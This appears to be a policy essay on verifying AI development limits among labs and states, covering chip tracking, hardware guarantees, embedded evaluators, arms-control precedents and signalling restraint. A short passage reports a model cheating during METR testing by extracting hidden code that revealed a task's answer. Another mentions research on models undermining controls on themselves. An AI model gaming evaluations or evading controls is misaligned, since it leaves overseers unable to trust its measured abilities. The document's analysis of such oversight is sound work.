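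Another option is to limit what a data centre can do. Chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering text queries. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The data centre could still answer customers' queries but could not train a large model efficiently.

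Hardware-enabled guarantees would build the check into the equipment. A security processor beside each AI chip would compare the chip's activity with its declared work, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In June 2026, however, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* still listed checks on chip use among the methods that need significant research before use.

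### Asking the people involved

Secret projects need staff, and staff may talk, as Vladimir Pasechnik did about the Soviet bioweapons programme. Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are both available now, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says they would probably be the most effective ways to find covert AI projects.

The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret. If each person who knows about a forbidden training run has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent with 200 people and 18 percent with 20. A company can lower that chance further by picking its most loyal employees. Secret projects may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

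Inspectors can interview employees and look for inconsistencies between their answers. A nervous or badly informed employee may contradict colleagues without hiding anything, and a well-prepared liar may keep their story consistent with everyone else's. Inspectors will learn fewer trade secrets if they ask only about the size of training runs rather than how the runs work.

The table ranks the methods by how well a finding would distinguish a forbidden run from innocent conduct if the method worked as intended. The order is a rough judgement. The methods include embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's.

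| Method, best separation first | Innocent causes of an alarm | How a breach could escape | Secrets at risk | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Faulty device | Backdoor, tampering or untracked chips | Few, if the device is sound | Needs research |
| Reruns and traffic records | Small differences between runs, lost records | Disguised work or a hidden cluster | Code and data, unless a trusted cluster protects them | Needs research |
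| Whistleblowers and interviews | Misunderstanding or a grudge | Few and loyal participants | Whatever the person knows | Ready |
| Embedded evaluators | Missing context | Work outside their agreed scope | Nearly everything they see | Pilot projects |
| Data centre inspection | Repairs or late paperwork | Declared chips doing forbidden work | Layout and number of chips | Ready |
| Chip and supply records | Resale or breakage | Smuggling or old stock | Customers and purchases | Partly ready |
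| Satellites and power readings | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, ordinary data centres | Small or disguised sites | Few | Ready for large sites |

The two best methods are not ready. An agreement signed this year would have to rely mainly on people and inspections.

### Two rough methods or one precise one

Several mediocre methods can replace an excellent one if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose one precise method catches 80 percent of breaches and gives a false alarm 2 percent of the time. Two rougher methods each catch 90 percent but give false alarms 10 percent of the time. When using the rougher methods, the parties count a breach only if both raise an alarm.

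| | Breaches found | False alarms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One precise method | 80% | 2% | 40 |
| One rough method | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Two rough methods with independent errors | 81% | 1% | 81 |
| Two rough methods, the second repeating half of the first's false alarms | 81% | 5% | 16 |

The two rough methods beat the precise one on both counts if their errors are independent, but most of that advantage disappears if they share half of their false alarms.

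Satellite images and electricity readings are a poor pair of checks because a cryptocurrency mine could cause a false alarm in both. A gap in the chip records and an employee's report have fewer causes in common, unless the employee is only reporting the same gap. The methods must also cover the same way of cheating, since more cameras in declared data centres would not reveal a hidden one.

### The openness that verification requires

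Even a reliable method is useless if the inspected party won't allow it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure a rival that the state is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information to attack.

Suppose a state's rival would trust it only after seeing 60 percent of its military sites, but could plan a successful attack after seeing 40 percent. Any inspection thorough enough to earn the rival's trust would also leave the state open to attack, so the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a limit. If seeing 30 percent were enough for trust, they could agree to inspections covering between 30 and 40 percent of the sites. Coe and Vaynman find evidence that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among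 the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War.

For an AI developer, the main danger of inspection is theft. An inspector who sees a model's weights or training methods could help a rival catch up, and a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets for sabotage. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that inspectors initially have continuing physical access to chips, and acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Baker and colleagues are less worried about disclosing data centre locations, noting that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were.

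Some methods largely avoid the trade-off between assurance and secrecy. Satellites need no permission and show only what is already visible from above, though they give little assurance. Hashes and secure hardware could give much more assurance while revealing very little. Baker and colleagues describe a protected computer that runs an agreed test on a lab's model and outputs only "pass" or "fail", so a rival learns whether the model complies but nothing about how it works. Embedded evaluators and resident inspectors do not avoid the trade-off, because the knowledge that makes them useful is also what a rival would want.

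Secure hardware has a problem of its own, however. Both sides have to believe that the device does only what its designers say.

### The H20 dispute

In May 2025 American lawmakers proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have location verification. Its supporters wanted to stop smuggling. That July the American government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and cited the American calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

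The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and the tracking proposal was not yet law, but the proposal alone was enough to make an ordinary chip look suspicious. American lawmakers saw tracking as a check on smugglers, while the Chinese government could see it as a way to spy on Chinese data centres or shut them down.

China's questions were ambiguous too. A government would have asked them if it feared sabotage, but also if it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. If China refused chips with location checks, American officials might conclude that it was protecting smugglers, although a government that feared that the chips could be shut down remotely would also refuse them.

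Fear of a hidden weakness is understandable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which appeared a few months before the dispute, mentions long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. It suggests that rivals design the security processor together and justify each choice. If they cannot cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed.

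Rivals could also take finished devices apart. If a manufacturer produces 1,000 compromised devices and inspectors examine one in every 1,000 devices at random, the inspectors have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one compromised device. With 100 compromised devices, the chance is only 10 percent. Inspectors must also be able to recognise the weakness when they examine a compromised device.

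Separating checks from punishments might have reduced the suspicion over the H20. A chip that can only report its rough location is less threatening than one that a foreign government can switch off. Baker and colleagues advise caution with devices that can be used for both checks and punishments, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of the off switch.

### Why safety claims need separate checks

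Counting chips cannot show whether a lab tested a model honestly. A lab could stay well below a training limit and still test a weaker version of its model, leave out the worst results or choose tests the model was sure to pass.

Secure hardware can solve part of this problem by showing that the model under test is the one the lab released. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing is still at an early stage, so even an authentic test may not measure the property that matters. Models can also cheat. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed one task's expected answer. Its score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such cheating, so two honest evaluators could have reported quite different abilities.

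OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's summary before publication. A rival would have had to wonder whether the team had removed anything.

Outside evaluators have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company could examine training records and unfinished models, and check whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere its agents work.

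### Evaluators inside the labs

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would follow suit. METR had already tried a more limited arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

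On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). SecureBio and Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

METR's first detailed results came in November. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It examined data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, though different analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

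Rivals cannot check most of the evidence behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers. The redactions illustrate Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the details that would best convince a rival might also help it develop AI faster. A company with something to hide could give the same reason. METR was able to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing material, which gives readers some idea of how much they are taking on trust.

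METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rival has more reason to trust METR's future approval because METR has shown that it will sometimes withhold it.

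OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

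These arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

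Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish a finding from conversations with staff only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

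Evaluators with enough access could check whether a company had stayed below a training limit, as well as its safety claims, since METR has already examined Anthropic's compute data. They could tell a rival the result without publishing the data. They would still miss a project that the company ran elsewhere and kept from them. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it easier to hold the two companies to the same standard, but a flaw in its methods could mislead everyone about both.

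### The dispute over contact with METR

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said the company had blamed how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He considered talking to METR part of his job.

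The researchers' letter added that Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled. A company protecting real secrets or one hiding safety problems could have acted as OpenAI did, so a rival can learn little about OpenAI's safety work from the firings.

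The firings could still make employees less willing to report problems, and rivals depend on such reports. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Clearer rules on contact with evaluators, such as Apollo's list of approved employees, might prevent another such dispute, but they also make it harder for employees to volunteer information. In the earlier example of a secret run that 200 people know about, cutting each person's chance of reporting it from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would lower the chance of discovery from 87 percent to 63 percent.

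## Explaining, signalling restraint and answering in steps

An evaluator or employee may know what a suspicious cluster is for, but a lab can also ask its rival directly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had a permanent body for such questions.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to handle questions about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the interim agreement on offensive missiles. Delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. When American intelligence saw a possible violation, officials in Washington decided whether to raise it. If they did, the American commissioner described the activity to the Soviet commissioner, who replied after consulting Moscow. The talks were confidential, so a government could change its conduct without admitting fault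 in public.

In 1973 the United States noticed new silos at Soviet missile bases. Missile silos would have broken the limit on launchers, but the Soviet Union said the new ones housed launch control posts. Instead of retaliating, the United States kept watching, concluded that the explanation was true and closed the matter in early 1977.

Other questions ended without agreement about who was right. The Americans complained that a Soviet air defence radar was tracking ballistic missiles during tests, which the treaty restricted. The Soviet Union denied any violation, but the activity soon stopped. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos hid them from satellites. The United States said the shelters kept bad weather off construction work, and later cut their size by about half.

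The commission also gave each side a place to report its own failures. In 1976 the Soviet side admitted, before the Americans had raised the matter, that it had missed a deadline for dismantling dozens of old launchers. It gave a new date and agreed to hold back sea trials of replacement submarines until then, and it kept both promises. Because the Soviet side disclosed the delay itself, the Americans did not have to guess whether it was the start of a larger breach.

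But the commission had no inspectors and no power to rule on a dispute. When the Americans raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, Soviet delegates falsely claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, and they could repeat this for as long as Moscow wanted. Caspar Weinberger, the American defense secretary, called the commission an "Orwellian memory hole". This charge was hard to answer because the commission's proceedings were confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the delegates had resolved a question or dropped it.

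AI labs could copy the confidential questions and the habit of self-reporting, but half-yearly sessions would be too infrequent. A lab that had to wait for the next one might get its answer after the forbidden training run had finished.

### Hotlines and advance notice

A hotline is faster. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson sent aircraft to help the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the rescue for an American entry into the war.

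Such a message works only if it reaches the people who are watching. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, and their alarm went up to President Yeltsin. The other side must also be willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

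### When a signal of restraint is believable

An explanation takes little effort to give, so a cheating lab can offer the same one as an honest lab. A signal that requires more sacrifice distinguishes the two only if the honest lab would make that sacrifice and the cheating lab would not.

Suppose a lab wants its rivals to believe that it has paused, so that they will pause too. An honest lab values their pause at 5 points. A lab that plans to keep training secretly values it at 8, because it can get ahead while the others are paused. If a lab loses 3 points by making a convincing gesture, both kinds of lab will make it, but if it loses 6, only the dishonest lab will. The dishonest lab will accept any loss that the honest lab would accept.

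*Demonstrating Restraint* finds the same problem for a state that wants to show it would not abuse a lead in AI. An aggressive state would gain more than a restrained one from calming its adversaries, so it would willingly accept any loss that is the same whatever it does later. The paper therefore argues that losses that depend on whether the state keeps its word are more promising. The table applies the paper's mechanisms to a lab that announces a six-week pause.

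| Mechanism | When the lab pays | Example | Would a cheat do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Moving researchers to safety work | Yes, if trust is worth more than the cost |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funding outside evaluators for a year | Yes, for the same reason |
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise with dates that evaluators can check | Only if it expects to escape exposure or punishment |
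| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit with a third party | Only if the deposit is too small or detection is unlikely |
| Foreclosure guarantee | When it gives up the option to cheat | Hardware that cannot train large models | Yes, if it has other hardware |

In the example, a lab that has won its rivals' trust gains 3 more points by cheating than by pausing. A deposit removes that gain if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is at least 3. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the deposit must be at least 6 points, and with a 20 percent chance, at least 15. An honest lab gets its deposit back unless a false alarm occurs, in which case it forfeits the deposit. If false alarms occur 2 percent of the time, an honest lab loses 0.12 points on average with the smaller deposit and 0.3 with the larger. Better verification therefore allows a smaller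 deposit, so an honest lab loses less on average.

Deposits also have problems. If the lab gets its money back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to cheat. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests keeping computer chips abroad indefinitely, where their owner could use them remotely but the host could seize them after a breach. The right amount is also hard to set, because a sum that looks large today may be trivial to the winner of an AI race. And a state that became powerful enough might take its deposit back by force.

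Anthropic's delay of its next model, announced in November 2026, combined the sunk cost of moving staff to safety work with a public promise. An insincere lab might also have moved staff if it expected its rivals to slow down in response. The promise to wait at least six weeks binds the company more firmly if someone can check it. The METR team already inside Anthropic could in principle confirm that pretraining had not begun, and the company would then risk its reputation with customers, staff and regulators if it started early.

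Reputation restrains a lab that still needs customers next year more than it restrains a state with overwhelming power, the hardest case in *Demonstrating Restraint*. But the other problem the paper raises, that intentions change, applies to companies too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause, so a rival might trust a six-week promise from it but not a two-year one. Regular contact helps because each meeting gives fresh evidence of what a party currently wants.

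A signal of restraint can also alarm the rival it is meant to calm. The paper warns that new American rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that such weapons were close. Likewise, a lab that announces it is delaying a model because the model is risky tells rivals that it expects the model to be powerful. Foreign governments may also not treat the announcement as the company's own. The paper cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

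### Osgood's graduated concessions

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood advised that when neither side trusts the other enough to negotiate, one side should announce a series of small concessions, carry out each on schedule and invite the other to reciprocate. The concessions should be easy to verify and should never weaken the first side's ability to defend itself. If the rival responds in kind, the next concessions can be larger. If the rival exploits a concession, the first side should resist that move and then resume the series.

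Unlike tit-for-tat, the plan continues even if the rival doesn't reciprocate at first. This can end a feud in which each side is waiting for the other, but one objection is that a rival will take the concessions and give nothing back. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

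Small steps limit this loss. Suppose a lab loses 1 point for each week it pauses while its rival races on, and gains 2 points for each week they both pause. A lab that commits to ten weeks at once risks 10 points. A lab that offers one week at a time and stops after two unmatched weeks risks 2. Each offer is worthwhile if the rival is more than one-third likely to match it. A greedy rival could still match several small steps in order to exploit a large one, so the steps should grow no faster than the lab's ability to check the response.

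### The nuclear cuts of 1991

The largest exchange of unilateral concessions came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. By contrast, the START treaty on strategic weapons, which the two had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

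The exchange shows that states can reciprocate quickly without a treaty. It is a weaker test of Osgood's plan, because relations were already good and Bush's opening move was large rather than gradual. Bush also had a reason to act that did not depend on trust. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials feared that the Soviet government would lose control of its smaller nuclear weapons, and a quick exchange could get them into safer storage.

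The American concessions were fairly safe because many of the weapons had lost their purpose once Soviet forces began leaving Eastern Europe. The United States would have lost little if Gorbachev had not reciprocated. An AI lab could make similarly safe concessions, such as publishing safety research or delaying a product it does not urgently need. These concessions would reveal less about the lab's willingness to make real sacrifices, but a frightened rival might still respond.

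Moving quickly also meant that the pledges were not legally binding and included no inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises, and the United States had no agreed way to check.

### A response rule for an unexplained cluster

These cases suggest how a lab could respond to one ambiguous event. Suppose two labs have agreed to keep every training run below 10²⁶ operations and to declare all large clusters. Lab A then finds that lab B has an undeclared cluster with the computing power of 30,000 H100 chips.

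At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the cluster would take 96 days to reach the limit. It might have been running for 14 days before A found it, and A would need 21 days to restart its own large training programme. If A wants to be ready by the time B could pass the limit, it has 61 days to decide. The time available depends heavily on the size of the cluster:

| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time left for A to decide |
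|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 289 days | 254 days |
| 30,000 H100s | 96 days | 61 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 29 days | None, A is already 6 days late |

Before the discovery, A thought there was a 5 percent chance that B was preparing a breach. An undeclared cluster is perhaps five times as likely if B is cheating, which raises the chance to 21 percent, enough to justify a question but not retaliation. The next table sets out the steps A could take. The table's percentages come from judging how much harm each step would do if B were innocent and how much it would prevent if B were guilty, so real labs would have to choose their own.

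| Step | Days after discovery | Minimum chance of cheating | What A does | How A can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1–7 | 5% | Asks B privately for an explanation and records | Withdraws the question |
| Inspection | 8–21 | 20% | Asks for a visit by a neutral inspector | Confirms in writing that B is cleared |
| Preparation | 22–61 | 50% | Reserves chips for a large run without starting it | Releases the chips |
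| Limited answer | By day 61, or later if prepared | 80% | Exceeds the limit by no more than B could have | Stops, and returns to the limit on stated terms |

**Query.** A bare denial should not settle the matter. In the Nottingham experiment, a claim of good intent changed the odds by a factor of about 2.5. If B's denial were as informative, it would lower A's estimate of the chance that B cheated from 21 to about 10 percent, still twice what it was before the discovery. Customer contracts and electricity records that A could check would lower it further. If B gives no proper answer within a week, and a cheat is three times as likely as an honest rival to stay silent, the estimate rises from 21 to 44 percent.

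If the inspector finds only customer work, and this is 20 times as likely from an honest lab, the estimated chance that B cheated falls from 44 to 4 percent, and A should promptly say that B is cleared. If the inspector finds an undeclared training run, and this is 20 times as likely from a cheat, the chance rises from 44 to 94 percent. A refusal to allow the inspection is harder to interpret, because B may be protecting trade secrets, which could also explain its earlier silence. A refusal might therefore only double the odds, which would raise the chance to 61 percent, enough for A to prepare but not to break the limit.

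Reserving chips is a reversible preparation that gives A more time to decide. If it cuts the time A needs to restart from 21 days to 5, A can wait until day 77 before deciding. But B may see the preparations and mistake them for a breach, so A should tell B what it is doing, why, and what would make it stop.

A limited answer, in which A also trains above the limit, comes last because A cannot fully undo it. A can delete the resulting model, but its researchers will remember what they learned. If A does go ahead, it should first announce the size of the run and its terms for returning to the limit. For example, A could promise to return 60 days after B declares the cluster, accounts for its computing time and accepts monitoring. B can then tell A's answer from a new defection, and knows that meeting the terms will end it.

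The deadlines also stop B from using the procedure to stall, since A moves to the next step if B doesn't answer. But with 100,000 chips, there is no time to take the steps in order. A would have to ask, request an inspection and start preparing on the same day, and even then it might be too late. An agreement could avoid this by requiring labs to declare a cluster of that size before they switch it on.

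If a breach might give B a permanent lead, A may want to act even when the chance that B has broken the agreement is below 80 percent. But a lower threshold makes it more likely that A will be the first to break the agreement, so the labs would do better to settle the figures together beforehand.

### The antitrust suit

American labs that tried to agree on such figures could face legal trouble. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk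 and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay.

The plaintiffs treat these few public statements as a real agreement, while David Sacks had suspected that they were empty. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain competition but lets them make the same decision independently, so a court may have to decide what the executives meant when they endorsed a goal that none of them had defined.

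Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption to begin.

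Even without a ruling, the threat of liability could discourage the exchanges that clear up false alarms. A lab that asks a competitor how many chips it is using, and for what, is requesting the sort of information that cartels share. Labs could reduce the risk by sending such questions through a regulator or an independent evaluator that returns only a finding on compliance. Even unilateral concessions, which seem safer than negotiated ones, could create legal risk. Osgood's method includes a public invitation to reciprocate, and the plaintiffs are using a public invitation and the replies to it as evidence of a deal.

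### US–China talks after the September summit

Governments do not face this legal problem, but the United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. They had already held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

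Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals less opaque to each other. The channel would therefore resemble the 1963 hotline more than the Standing Consultative Commission, which discussed treaty limits.

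The American and Chinese governments describe the scope of their channel differently. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", meaning superintelligence, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, referred to "AI-related incidents". If an ordinary AI agent broke into a foreign computer network, Chinese officials might expect a warning that the Americans did not think they had to give, and would then see the Americans' silence as concealment.

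EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two governments had not announced a date for the next exchange. They also had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

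A government also cannot report an incident it does not know about. In July OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the US government could not have explained the intrusion until OpenAI had recognised it as its own and reported it. A working channel would need rules requiring labs to report incidents quickly to their own governments.

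Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a friendly hour-long meeting amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
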